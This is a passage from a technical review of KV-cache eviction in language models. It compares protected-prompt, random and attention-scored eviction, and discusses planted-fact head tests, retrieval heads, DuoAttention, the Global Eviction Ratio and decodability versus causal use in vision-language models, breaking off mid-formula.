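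The main test used 162 questions from LongBench, with prompts cut to at most 1,920 tokens. After the model processed the whole prompt, the software reduced the cache to 256 tokens, keeping the same ones in every head. The reserved sections at the front and back held 26 tokens each. The front section covered the start token, the instructions and about ten tokens of the passage. The back section initially covered the end of the question and the marker that opens the model's turn. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 31.5 with the full cache.

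| Eviction rule | No protection | Both ends protected |
|---|---|---|
| H2O's score | 3.8 | 29.0 |
| Least recently used | 1.1 | 28.2 |
| Random | 2.7 | 25.0 |
| First four tokens and a recency window | 2.7 | 18.4 |

Without protection, the model mostly produced repeated fragments. Garcia tested simplified versions of the published methods, so users of the originals should expect higher scores than these. An inspection of the original code for H2O, SnapKV, Quest and Ada-KV (which lets budgets differ between heads) showed that all four keep a window of recent tokens, but none reserves places for the first tokens.

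Both ends of the prompt contributed to the score. The least-recently-used rule scored 17.5 when Garcia used all 52 protected places for the beginning, 19.1 when they all went to the end, and 28.3 when they were divided equally. Since the beginning includes the attention sink, this test too combines the effect of keeping the sink with that of keeping the instructions.

With both ends of the prompt protected, random eviction kept about 11 percent of the other prompt tokens but reached four-fifths of the full cache's score. The model had read the entire passage and the question before the eviction, so this result does not show that it needed only a random ninth of each passage. A model normally predicts the first token of its answer at the end of this reading pass. Many LongBench answers are a name or a short phrase, so the model may have done much of the work of answering by then.

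Random eviction scored about 3 points lower than the least-recently-used rule. The difference was not statistically significant, but the two also failed a test for equivalence within 2 points. With 512 tokens, they were almost equal, at 28.9 and 28.5. They were also close on stories of about 32,000 tokens, where Qwen2.5-3B scored 17.2 with the full cache, 10.8 with the least-recently-used rule and 10.3 with random eviction, both with the ends protected.

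Scoring tokens still made a difference in some models after protection. On Mistral-7B, the least-recently-used rule reached 18.8 and H2O's score 20.1, against 23.4 for the full cache. A version of Ada-KV in which each head chose its own tokens reached 22.3, closing about three-quarters of the gap between the least-recently-used rule and the full cache. This 3.5-point gain was smaller than the 14 points that protection had added to the least-recently-used rule.

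In a needle test, by contrast, the choice of eviction rule mattered more than protecting the ends. Garcia hid one fact in about 64,000 tokens of unrelated text and gave Qwen3-4B a cache of 4,096 tokens. The model scored 28.2 with the full cache. With the ends protected, it scored 11.2 under the least-recently-used rule, 3.0 under random eviction and 2.2 under H2O's score. Protection added little to the least-recently-used rule, which scored 9.8 without it. Nearly all of that rule's success came from facts near the beginning of the text. It scored 2.4 for facts in the middle and 1.5 for facts near the end.

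Protecting the ends does not protect a fact that lies between them, so retrieval depends on whether the eviction rule keeps that fact. In Gemma-3-4B, which retrieves well from such long texts, the least-recently-used rule scored 27.3 with the ends protected. Ada-KV, which selects entries separately for each head, scored 80.3 with the same budget, as high as the full cache. The entries needed to find the fact fitted into 6 percent of the cache, but the least-recently-used rule usually failed to keep them.

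### Where scores still help

Code was the only task in Wang and colleagues' tests on which a scored method beat random eviction at more than one model size. On LiveCodeBench, TriAttention led random eviction by 2.3 points with Qwen3-14B and by 2.8 points with Qwen3-32B. The programming prompts average 557 tokens, about six times the MATH500 average, and the longest take up half of the 3,072-token budget. Because both methods keep the prompt, long prompts leave less room for the trace, so choosing well which trace tokens to keep may matter more.

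A small cache budget alone does not seem to produce the gap on code. On the mathematics and science tasks, Wang and colleagues reduced the cache to as little as a sixteenth of its full size with Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-reasoning, and random eviction still scored within a few points of TriAttention or higher. They suggest that code differs because a program may define a name once and use it much later without repeating the definition. They have not tested this by comparing problems with short and long prompts.

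Some budgets are too small to hold the whole prompt. With a budget of 256 entries on MATH500, random eviction could no longer run on Phi-4-reasoning, while the performance of VaSE, which scores prompt tokens like any others, declined more gradually. A method must then choose which parts of the prompt to keep, and the reasoning results do not justify choosing them at random, because a question states most of its details only once.

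## A planted fact: how many attention heads must keep it

On MATH500, deleting the same old tokens from every head did no more harm than letting each head delete different ones, probably because the reasoning restates what later steps need. To prevent restatement, Wang and colleagues also planted a fact that the text states only once, chose which key-value heads would keep it, and asked the model for it at the end.

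### The same fact in one head, two heads or eight

Each fact was a statement such as "Let zq = 4729", with a new variable and four-digit value each time. Wang and colleagues inserted it into model-written solutions to MATH500 problems, after checking that the solutions contained neither the variable nor the value. They fed the whole text to Qwen3-4B one token at a time, so eviction worked as it does during decoding, but the model had no chance to repeat the fact.

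The question came 1,536 tokens after the fact, with 15 rounds of eviction in between. The chosen heads kept the fact throughout, and the other heads deleted it at the first opportunity. Every head evicted other entries at random. The table shows how often the model gave the correct value.

| Heads that keep the fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| The second-best single head | 1% |
| The best single head | 3% |
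| These two heads together | 60% |
| Three heads | 83% |
| All eight heads | 99% |

Qwen3-4B has eight key-value heads in each of its 36 layers. Keeping the fact in "all eight" meant keeping all of its entries, so "one head" seems to mean the head with a given number in every layer, or 36 heads in total. Keeping the fact in only those 36 heads was almost useless.

If the two best heads had given the model two separate chances to find the value, it would have succeeded in about 4 percent of trials, not 60. One likely reason is that a layer adds its heads' outputs, so two weak signals together can make the correct digit more probable than any other digit. The scoring also exaggerates the jump, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. If each digit were independently right with a probability of 0.42, the model would give the full value 3 percent of the time, and raising that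 probability to 0.88 would increase this to 60 percent.

### Measuring partial recall

Wang and colleagues therefore used a second measure that gives credit for partial recovery. Let L be the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct value in a given condition. L_kept is the same quantity when every head keeps the fact, and L_deleted when none does. Recall is

R = Σ (L − L_deleted) / Σ (L_kept − L_deleted)

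with both sums taken over all the test texts. R is 0 if the surviving copies are worth nothing and 1 if they are worth as much as a complete set.

R is based on the average log-probability, not the share of correct answers. That average was −0.19 with the fact kept everywhere and −13.59 with it deleted everywhere, so an R of 0.5 corresponds to −6.89, or a typical probability of about one in a thousand. R can therefore detect a head's contribution even when the model almost never answers correctly.

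In one test, the answer required two facts, each kept in a different head. R was 0.31 with both facts, but only 0.10 or 0.16 with just one. The model can therefore combine facts kept in different heads.

Another test scattered a single fact across the heads, giving each token to a different head from the token before it, so no head held a readable stretch of the sentence. The model still gave the value in 33 percent of trials, compared with 39 percent when the same amount of the fact was kept as an intact sentence, and R was almost the same (0.75 and 0.76). Beyond the first layer, the entry for a digit can already contain material from the tokens before it, including the variable's name, so a head may be able to match the digit to the question without holding the rest of the sentence.

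Keeping contiguous tokens made little difference on real MATH500 solutions either. Keeping old text in blocks of up to 64 tokens worked as well as keeping scattered tokens. Accuracy fell only with blocks of 256 tokens, when each head's budget had room for just two or four blocks.

The planted-fact results come from one model and one kind of fact. Only three of Qwen3-4B's eight heads preserved a usable trace of the fact by themselves, and other models may distribute such information across their heads differently.

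### Heads that copy from the text

Wang and colleagues relate this specialization to "retrieval heads", which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified with needle tests in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. In that paper, a head copies a token if its largest attention weight falls on that token in the needle and the model generates the same token at that step. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens it copies, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

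Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and counted every head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. In models from four families, only 3 to 6 percent of heads qualified, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. Further training on long texts or conversations left the retrieval heads largely unchanged.

Because the score depends on attention weights, Wu and colleagues also tested the models with these heads masked. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 percent of the total, brought every model's needle score below 50. Masking 50 random heads lowered the scores much less. When they masked only the strongest retrieval heads, the answers became incomplete. For a needle about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. As they masked more heads, the model made up answers more often.

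These partial answers agree with the planted-fact results, because in both cases the model combines information from several heads to produce a detail. But masking a head removes everything it contributes, including what it reads from the question. The planted-fact experiment changes only whether the head still holds the fact, so it is better evidence about stored entries.

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) questions the copying criterion because it can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the model paraphrases a passage or reasons about it. The paper also cites evidence that heads identified by copying in one domain are less useful in others. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses copying frequency to find retrieval heads, which it optimizes with the aim of improving long-context models.

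### DuoAttention: a full cache for some heads

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, identified heads by their effect on the model's output instead. Their method gives some heads a full cache and the others a StreamingLLM cache, which holds only the attention sinks and recent tokens. To decide which heads need the full cache, they gave each key-value head a gate α between 0 and 1 and mixed the two kinds of attention:

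output = α × full attention + (1 − α) × attention to sinks and recent tokens

All gates start at 1. The model then reads long texts and has to recall ten passkeys hidden in them. Training adjusts only the gates, and it penalizes both the size of the gates and changes in the model's final vectors at the passkey tokens. A gate stays high only if restricting its head would noticeably change the output.

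DuoAttention roughly matched the original model on needle tests when it gave a full cache to a quarter of the heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B. It did the same with half of the key-value heads in a long-context version of Llama-3-8B, on texts of up to about a million tokens. H2O, TOVA and StreamingLLM failed these tests with the same amount of memory. DuoAttention also came close to the full cache on most LongBench tasks.

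These shares are much larger than the 3 to 6 percent of heads that Wu and colleagues found. Shared entries explain part of the difference for Llama-3-8B, where four query heads use each key-value head. If 5 percent of the query heads were retrieval heads, distributed at random, about 19 percent of the key-value heads would serve at least one (1 − 0.95⁴). That is still well below half, and Llama-2-7B does not share entries. The researchers chose the shares themselves, so smaller ones might have been enough. But they also found that selecting heads by attention patterns worked much worse than selecting them by output, so some important heads are probably hard to identify from their attention weights.

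Restricting heads without such a selection can sharply reduce accuracy. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) limited 20 to 30 of every 32 heads in Llama-3-8B to recent tokens. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell from 65.7 to between 23.8 and 29.3, which is close to guessing. Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences between heads. But the version with the most unrestricted heads scored lowest, and it also had the shortest window of recent tokens. The restricted heads apparently also lost their attention sinks, which DuoAttention keeps, so the drop may have little to do with retrieval.

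DuoAttention shows that many heads can do without distant tokens, but it doesn't show that the model as a whole can, because the remaining heads still keep every token in their caches.

### Counting the answer tokens that no head has kept

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues measured complete loss with what they call the Global Eviction Ratio. It is the share of the answer's tokens in the passage that have no surviving entry in any head:

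Global Eviction Ratio = answer tokens missing from every head / all answer tokens

The researchers tested two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three Qwen-2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion. The seven tasks ask questions about short passages, most of them about invented people and things. The passages range from 32-word biographies to texts of about 1,100 words that require several steps of reasoning. They ranked cache entries by how much attention they expected each to receive from later queries, and evicted between 10 and 90 percent of them. One version evicted the lowest-ranked entries within each section of the text, and the other compared entries across heads.

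Near 90 percent eviction, the rate of invented answers rose sharply in all five models. The Global Eviction Ratio also rose, and the two were strongly correlated. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues describe this as a phase transition. In their account, the model keeps answering correctly until eviction has cut every route to the answer.

The evidence for a general threshold at 90 percent eviction is weak. That was the highest level tested, so the results fit either an abrupt transition or a decline that keeps getting steeper. And on passages about several linked subjects, the 3- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models got worse roughly in proportion to the share evicted, rather than abruptly.

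The shortness of the passages also matters, because evicting 90 percent of a 32-word biography leaves only a few entries per head, whereas a longer text would leave hundreds. In Shi's tests with longer RULER texts, two methods evicted the same share and scored within 4 points of the full cache.

The correlation does not show that complete loss caused the wrong answers. Evicting more entries makes complete loss more common but also does other damage, so errors and the ratio would rise together even if complete loss caused few of the errors. A better test would hold the level of eviction fixed and compare questions whose answer tokens survived with questions whose answer tokens did not.

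### Eight independent chances

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues use a simple formula to explain why moderate eviction does little harm. Suppose k heads could each give the model access to a token, and each keeps it independently with probability p. The chance that at least one keeps it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For eight heads and one round of eviction, the formula gives a 0.90 chance that at least one head keeps the fact if each head keeps a quarter of its entries (p = 0.25), and a 0.57 chance if each keeps a tenth (p = 0.10). The chance of complete loss therefore rises from 10 to 43 percent. The increase is steep but smooth, so the formula does not require a phase transition.

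Real heads are unlikely to choose independently, because they rank the same text by similar criteria. Wang and colleagues' eviction logs for Qwen3-4B on MATH500 allow a check, because they record how many of the tokens written 1,000 to 2,000 tokens earlier were still in the cache. The prediction in the table applies the formula with k = 8 to the share of tokens that a single head keeps.

| Method | Kept by a single head | Predicted for at least one head | Measured for at least one head |
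|---|---|---|---|
| Random eviction | 18.8% | 81% | 77.6% |
| VaSE | 8.6% | 51% | 36.8% |
| TriAttention | 12.7% | 66% | 19.9% |

The formula works well for random eviction, where the draws are independent, but fails badly for TriAttention, whose heads keep nearly the same tokens. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues used different methods, models and texts, but they also ranked entries by a score, so the formula probably overstates how many tokens survived in their experiments.

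The formula also doesn't fit the report by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues that models of different sizes collapse at similar levels of eviction. Their smallest Qwen model has two key-value heads per layer, and the largest has eight. With a tenth of the entries kept, the formula gives a survival chance of 19 percent for two heads and 57 percent for eight, so the smaller model should fail at much milder eviction.

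Counting heads in all layers would make the numbers more similar, but complete loss should then almost never happen. The larger Llama model has 256 key-value heads over its 32 layers, and the chance that all of them independently drop the same token would be about two in a trillion (0.9²⁵⁶). A visible rise in complete loss would mean that the heads evict the same tokens far more often than they would if they acted independently.

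### Why survival in one head is not access

The Global Eviction Ratio counts a token as accessible if at least one head has kept it. In the planted-fact experiment, the model almost always failed to retrieve a fact that survived in only one head. The two findings are compatible, because evicting a token from every head can guarantee failure even if keeping it in one head does not guarantee success. However, the ratio may miss many of the failures that eviction causes.

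The independence formula can show how many. With eight heads, the chances for a single token are as follows.

| Where the token survives | Each head keeps 25% | Each head keeps 10% |
|---|---|---|
| In no head | 10% | 43% |
| In exactly one head | 27% | 38% |
| In two or more heads | 63% | 19% |

At the smaller budget, two-thirds of the surviving tokens are kept in only one head. If the model needs a token to be kept in at least two heads, the share of accessible tokens falls from 63 percent at the larger budget to 19 percent at the smaller one, while the share kept in at least one head falls only from 90 to 57 percent. Requiring two heads may still overstate how many tokens are accessible, because the pair that recovered 60 percent of the planted facts consisted of the two strongest heads.

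An answer of several tokens is even harder to preserve. In their theoretical argument, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues treat the answer as reachable if the model can reach any one of its tokens, but one digit does not reveal a four-digit number. If each of four digits survived somewhere with probability 0.57, independently of the others, all four would survive only 11 percent of the time.

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues recognize that a token's survival does not always ensure a correct answer, because some answers were wrong even when the ratio was low. They attribute these failures to rigidity, in which many heads concentrate on the same few tokens and cannot redirect their attention after those tokens are removed. The planted-fact results suggest a simpler possibility, that too few heads still held the answer. Counting the heads that kept each answer token would help separate the two explanations.

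### Copies in the entries of later tokens

A token evicted from every head may still have left its content in later tokens, which could read it before the eviction. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues assume that such copies are negligible, and their argument that complete loss forces the model to guess depends on this assumption. They support it with the correlation, near 90 percent eviction, between the Global Eviction Ratio and invented answers. But at that level most of the later tokens' entries have been evicted too, so any copies would usually be lost with the original. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about copies under milder eviction.

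The planted-fact experiment tests the assumption more directly. When every head deleted the fact, the model never gave the correct value. It typically assigned that value a probability of about one in 800,000, far below the one in 10,000 expected from a blind guess among four-digit numbers. The model had probably processed several hundred tokens after the fact before the first eviction, since fifteen evictions spaced 64 tokens apart cover less than two-thirds of the distance to the question. Many of those tokens' entries survived the random eviction, but they held no usable copy of the number.

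The text around the fact was an unrelated mathematics problem, so carrying the number forward would have done little to help the model process it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, passages relevant to the task often still influenced the model after their entries were removed. Whether later entries preserve something may therefore depend on how relevant it is to the text that follows and how precisely the model must reproduce it. A four-digit number is useless unless all its digits survive, but a misleading extract can push the model towards a wrong answer even if later entries don't preserve it exactly.

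Punctuation is a plausible place for such copies. Chen and colleagues found that separators such as commas, full stops and line breaks receive far more attention in Llama-3-8B than nouns and verbs do. They proposed that a separator collects the content of the segment before it. Their method, SepLLM, lets each token attend only to the first few tokens, all earlier separators and the most recent tokens. A separator can attend to its own segment while that segment is recent. Once the segment is no longer recent, later tokens can get its content only through separators.

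They applied this restriction to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without retraining it. All the reduced caches in the table include the first three tokens. "Cache" is the average share of the full cache in use.

| Other tokens kept | GSM8K score | GSM8K cache | MMLU score | MMLU cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.8 | 100% | 65.7 | 100% |
| Separators and 256 recent tokens | 77.2 | 47% | 64.7 | 45% |
| 380 recent tokens | 70.9 | 48% | 63.4 | 53% |
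| 256 recent tokens | 69.7 | 26% | 62.1 | 38% |

On GSM8K, keeping separators scored 6.3 points higher than keeping a longer recent window, with nearly the same share of the cache. Chen and colleagues conclude that separators contain the content of their segments. Keeping tokens at fixed intervals worked significantly worse, so the benefit does not come merely from sampling the text evenly.

The scores do not show how the separators help, though. The GSM8K prompts begin with eight solved examples, and most questions are short enough to stay within the recent window for much of the solution. The separators may therefore help by preserving the layout of the examples. Some may also act as attention sinks, so deleting them could lower accuracy even if they held no content. Replacing only their values with those of separators from another text would test whether their content matters.

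A needle test comes closer to testing content. Chen and colleagues report that SepLLM finds the needle in most cases, while StreamingLLM cannot. Once the needle is outside the recent window, a layer with SepLLM's restriction can get information about it only through separators. But some versions of SepLLM keep full attention in the first layer, or in the first and last, and those layers can still attend to the needle directly.

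Training can also create copies that an ordinary model would not make. Chen and colleagues trained some models with the restriction in place, which forces them to pass distant content through separators. *Sep-Latent* (2026) similarly reduces attention to written reasoning steps gradually during training, so that the model learns to store their content in the separators. Success with such training shows that separators can carry earlier content, but not how much they carry in a model trained in the usual way.

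## Content that can be read out of a model but is not used

A cache entry can clearly hold some content without the model using it. Testing how stored information relates to causal use requires measuring both on the same entries. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal* for vision-language models, which turn an image into a few hundred tokens and store keys and values for them as they do for words.

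The experiments used Gemma-4-12B, which feeds pixels into the language model almost directly, and InternVL3.5-8B, which first processes them with a separate image encoder. The questions came from TextVQA, a dataset whose questions require reading text in photographs, such as the name on a shop sign.

### Three measurements for each region

Zhou and colleagues divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid, with each region covering about 16 tokens. For each region, they measured recoverable content, attention and causal use.

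To measure recoverable content, they trained a small separate network (a decoder) to reconstruct the image from the keys and values in the model's first layer. They scored each region by correlating the edges in its reconstruction with those in the original, then subtracting the same correlation after shuffling the entries' positions within the image. The subtraction removes the part of the correlation that the decoder would achieve whichever entries it received.

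The attention score is the attention from the question's tokens to the region, averaged over the heads of three layers. Eviction methods for images commonly rank tokens this way.

For causal use, they masked the region's entries and calculated

drop = log p(correct answer | full cache) − log p(correct answer | cache without the region)

The measure is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the correct answer's tokens when it is fed that answer instead of writing its own. It can therefore fall when the model becomes less confident in the correct answer, even if the answer it would have written stays the same. A drop of 1 means that the correct answer became about 2.7 times less likely.

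A separate check supports this measure. In 52 of the 72 test images, text-recognition data showed where the answer was written. A region containing the answer had a larger drop than a region without it in 79 percent of comparisons for Gemma and 77 percent for InternVL. Chance would give 50 percent.

### Comparing regions within an image

Zhou and colleagues compared regions only with others in the same image, because images differ in sharpness, clutter and difficulty. They ranked each image's 16 regions by recoverable content and by causal use, and removed from both rankings whatever they could predict from six other properties: attention, the amount of edges, the variety of pixel values, row, column and distance from the centre. Without this step, the rankings might correlate only because, for example, central regions are both easy to redraw and likely to contain the answer.

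They preregistered the analysis, setting its rules in advance, including the smallest correlation of interest, 0.15. They used 48 images to set the direction of the expected effect, which was positive, and tested it on 72 others. The decoder had not been trained on any of these images. With 72 images, the test had about a 90 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. The table gives the results with 95 percent confidence intervals.

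| Rank correlation | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable content and causal use | −0.009 (−0.076 to 0.057) | −0.052 (−0.113 to 0.010) |
| Attention and causal use | 0.113 (0.044 to 0.182) | 0.120 (0.053 to 0.183) |
| Recoverable content and attention | −0.068 (−0.130 to −0.007) | −0.088 (−0.156 to −0.017) |
| Amount of edges and causal use | 0.005 (−0.058 to 0.072) | 0.039 (−0.017 to 0.094) |

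Recoverable content did not predict causal use in either model. This is more convincing because the same method did find a relationship between attention and causal use on the same images. Decoder noise is an unlikely explanation, since two separately trained decoders gave similar scores (reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.89). For Gemma, the result was the same when the decoder read entries from two deeper layers.

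Attention only weakly predicts causal use, accounting for about 1 percent of the variation within an image. A correlation over all 16 regions may understate how useful attention is, though. Where the researchers could locate the answer, it usually lay in a single region. The other 15 probably matter little, so most of the ranking is noise. Attention was better at identifying the regions that contained the answer, ranking them above other regions in 73 percent of comparisons for Gemma and 80 percent for InternVL.

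Recoverable content did this in only 39 and 42 percent of comparisons, which is worse than chance. The regions with the answer were therefore somewhat harder to redraw than the rest, perhaps because small lettering is harder for a decoder to reproduce than large shapes. Zhou and colleagues had said in advance that any departure from 50 percent would be a warning about their main result. This departure means that recoverability and importance are not simply unrelated, but it does not support the idea that recoverable content marks important regions.

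Attention can predict a deletion's effect much better when the deletion and the attention weights concern the same layer and the same query. Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, tested this on text with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They masked each of eight short passages in a prompt at a single layer and measured how far the model's preference between two answers shifted. The rank correlation between a passage's attention and the size of the shift was 0.35 to 0.57 in the first layer and 0.70 to 0.76 in a middle layer. Combining the exact change in the heads' outputs with the answer's sensitivity to that layer gave correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. In the image study, the attention came from the question's tokens in three layers, while the drop covered every token of the answer, which leaves more room for the two to differ.

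### Evicting regions and single tokens

Practical eviction removes many entries at once, so Zhou and colleagues also tested recoverable content as an eviction rule. Such a rule could delete easily recovered content first, since it might be redundant, or keep it, since it might be valuable. The main test deleted the regions with the most recoverable content first, after adjusting the scores for the covariates. The table shows the average drop in the correct answer's log-probability, so smaller drops are better.

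| Model | Regions evicted | Least attention first | Most recoverable first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 4 of 16 | 0.25 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 of 16 | 0.68 | 3.20 | 3.04 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 12 of 16 | 2.84 | 5.49 | 5.17 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 4 of 16 | 0.30 | 1.54 | 1.79 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8 of 16 | 0.83 | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 12 of 16 | 2.49 | 5.35 | 6.35 |

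Evicting by recoverable content never differed significantly from evicting at random, while evicting by attention was always significantly better. With half the regions evicted, Gemma scored 56 on the questions under eviction by attention and 33 under random eviction, compared with 66 with the full cache.

The unadjusted scores beat random eviction when only four regions were removed, with drops of 0.77 for Gemma and 0.63 for InternVL. The adjustment removed this advantage, so the advantage probably came from texture, position or attention. The opposite rule, deleting the least recoverable regions first, did no better than random for Gemma and worse than random for InternVL. The evidence on this opposite rule is less direct, because Zhou and colleagues estimated the damage by adding up the drops for single regions.

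Evicting individual tokens instead of regions changed the result. Deleting the most recoverable half of the tokens was safer than deleting a random half, by 1.29 for Gemma and 1.13 for InternVL. The advantages were 0.97 and 1.31 with three-quarters of the tokens deleted, and there was no clear difference with one-quarter deleted. At this finer scale, recoverability does indicate something about use, but a high score marks tokens that the model can spare. Attention remained the better eviction rule at every budget. With half of the tokens deleted, it beat random eviction by 3.61 for Gemma and 2.25 for InternVL.

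The attention rule's success does not seem to depend much on the question. Thirty-four of the images came with two questions, and in 88 percent of these the two answers differed. In an exploratory analysis outside the preregistered plan, Zhou and colleagues compared the quarter of tokens that attention would keep for each question. The two sets shared 87 percent of their combined tokens for Gemma and 74 percent for InternVL, compared with 14 percent expected by chance. Attention appears to mark the generally conspicuous parts of a photograph. In Shi and Gu's needle tests on text, by contrast, the eviction rule mostly failed without the question. A photograph may have so few places with text that the same tokens serve most questions, which is not true of a long document.

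### What removing one region can miss

A region of an image can look less important than it is if another region holds the same information, for example when a street name appears on two signs. InternVL's encoder adds to this redundancy by mixing information between parts of the image before the language model stores any entries, so one region's entries may hold content from another. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat InternVL's single-region drops as lower bounds on each region's importance.

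Removing the whole image lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.1 for Gemma and 9.9 for InternVL, typically making the answer about 3,300 and 20,000 times less likely, respectively. Much of this reliance on the image was local. Where the researchers could locate the answer in the image, removing the regions that contained it lowered the log-probability by an average of 3.23 more for Gemma and 4.16 more for InternVL than removing other regions. These differences are about two-fifths of the drop from removing the whole image.

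TextVQA suits this method because its answers tend to lie in one part of the image. A question about the mood of a scene or the number of people in a crowd might draw on most of the image, and the relationship between what can be recovered and what the model uses could be different for such questions. The regions are also coarse, which matters because the results for regions differ from those for tokens. The study includes only one model of each type, so it cannot separate the effect of the image encoder from other differences between the two models.

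The decoder is also limited to recovering pixels, which are only one kind of content. A model could store the word on a sign in a form that no decoder can turn back into drawn letters. Comparing the two models suggests that this happens. Gemma's cache held 2.68 times as much recoverable content per region as InternVL's, but InternVL scored higher on the questions, 73 to Gemma's 66. The decoder method comes from *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (Zhou, Wu and Jiang, 2026), a privacy study that found a sharper contrast. Its decoders recovered 21 of 24 access codes from the image tokens of a Gemma 4 model and none from those of an InternVL model, although they did recover the code's location in the image.

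The study is therefore evidence that recoverable pixels do not indicate use, though some other measure of content might. It also provides little evidence about KVzip, which scores an entry by the attention it receives while the model repeats the text, rather than by what a separate decoder can extract.

### Stored information in small text models

Researchers can separate stored from used information more cleanly in very small models trained on artificial tasks. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to continue sequences of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent one that is still open. Nesting depth, which is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 over the sequence ([{}]), does not determine that bracket's type.

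Probes could read the nesting depth of the brackets from the models' vectors, and on harder versions of the task their estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. But removing the directions that encoded depth did not lower accuracy. Masking the attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while masking a random earlier token lowered it by 1.4 points. For the closing bracket's query, the mask has the same effect as deleting one cache entry.

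However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys, they found that the directions encoding depth and distance help determine where the second layer attends. Removing information at one point in a network and seeing no effect therefore does not show that the model never uses it. Information can also remain readable after the model has stopped using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports that in image models that count objects, probes could read the count well from the objects' tokens in the final layer, but replacing those tokens no longer changed the answer.

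### Knowing the type of an answer

The evidence that stored content goes unused is weaker for full-sized language models under eviction. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, who proposed the Global Eviction Ratio, also trained linear probes to predict the type of each answer from their models' hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. They used eight types, such as person, location, number and event, and the probes made these predictions while the model ran with a reduced cache.

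When close to 90 percent of the cache was evicted, the probes could still identify some types, even though the models often invented answers. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues conclude that information can survive compression without the model using it.

Knowing which of eight types an answer belongs to provides at most 3 bits of information, much less than knowing the answer itself. The question alone may also reveal the type. For example, "In which city are the monuments?" asks for a location whatever the passage contains. The hidden states presumably reflect the question, so a probe could succeed even if nothing from the passage had survived. A useful control would pair the same questions with unrelated passages. Only the part of the probe's score above that baseline would be evidence that content from the passage survived.

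The comparison also relies on averages, so a high probe score and a high rate of invented answers at the same level of eviction could come partly from different questions. The probe would have to succeed on the questions that the model got wrong to show that stored information went unused.

The opposite mismatch also occurred at milder levels of eviction, where probe scores sometimes fell early while the models kept answering correctly. A model that still names the right city has evidently kept the information needed to do so. A falling probe score therefore shows only that the types became harder for a linear classifier to separate, not that the content was lost.

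In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used a more specific probe, without evicting any tokens. They gave models 100 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them. A probe on the last token's vector in the best layer could identify almost perfectly which pair contained the answer, even when the model answered wrongly. The wording of the question alone cannot explain this result, because the pair's position depends on the text. But choosing one of 100 positions takes less than 7 bits, while the identifier the model must produce has 128 bits. The model may have found the right pair and then failed to copy the identifier, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing where an answer is differs from being able to cite it.

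Even when a probe recovers the right answer to a question the model gets wrong, the information may still have reached the model's output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that always chooses the first of its options, although the right option can be determined from the score it assigns to the second. A probe on the model's last vector would be correct on every question the model gets wrong, but the scores contain the same information, and the error occurs only in the final choice. Detecting information that fails to reach the output would require comparing the probe with a second probe trained on the scores for the same questions.

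## The low-attention remainder: deleting it, averaging it, and gains from removing it

Most eviction methods delete entries that each receive little attention. But a head can have thousands of such entries, and their small weights can add up to a large share of its total attention. Some researchers replace the deleted entries with averages and report better scores at the same budget. Others report that models answer better without the entries. Both results depend on how a head's output changes when it loses many entries at once.

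### The error from deleting many entries

Let S be the set of entries a head keeps and E the set it evicts. For a given query, let Z_S and Z_E be the sums of exp(q·kᵢ / √d) over the two sets, and let o_S and o_E be the outputs the head would produce if it read only S or only E. The evicted share of attention is

ρ = Z_E / (Z_S + Z_E)

The full output is a weighted average of the two partial outputs:

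o = (1 − ρ) o_S + ρ o_E

After eviction the head outputs o_S, so the missing part is

o − o_S = ρ (o_E − o_S)

Its size is the error Shi and Gu calculated for small sets of kept entries. For a single evicted entry, it is the deletion formula with the sign reversed.

Suppose the kept entries hold 0.70 of the attention and their values average 1, while 1,000 other entries have a weight of 0.0003 each and values that average 0.2. The full output is 0.76. Deleting one of the thousand with an average value changes the output by less than 0.0002, but deleting them all raises it to 1.00. If their values had also averaged 1, deleting them all would have changed nothing. The remainder therefore matters to the head's output only if it holds a noticeable share of the attention and its average value differs from that of the kept entries.

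*The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured an evicted share of about 0.2, even though its method learns which entries a model can do without.

### Replacing evicted entries with averages

Gu and colleagues group the evicted entries into clusters and store one entry for each cluster, with the average key k̄ and the average value v̄. An average of n entries enters the attention formula with the term

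n × exp(q·k̄ / √d)

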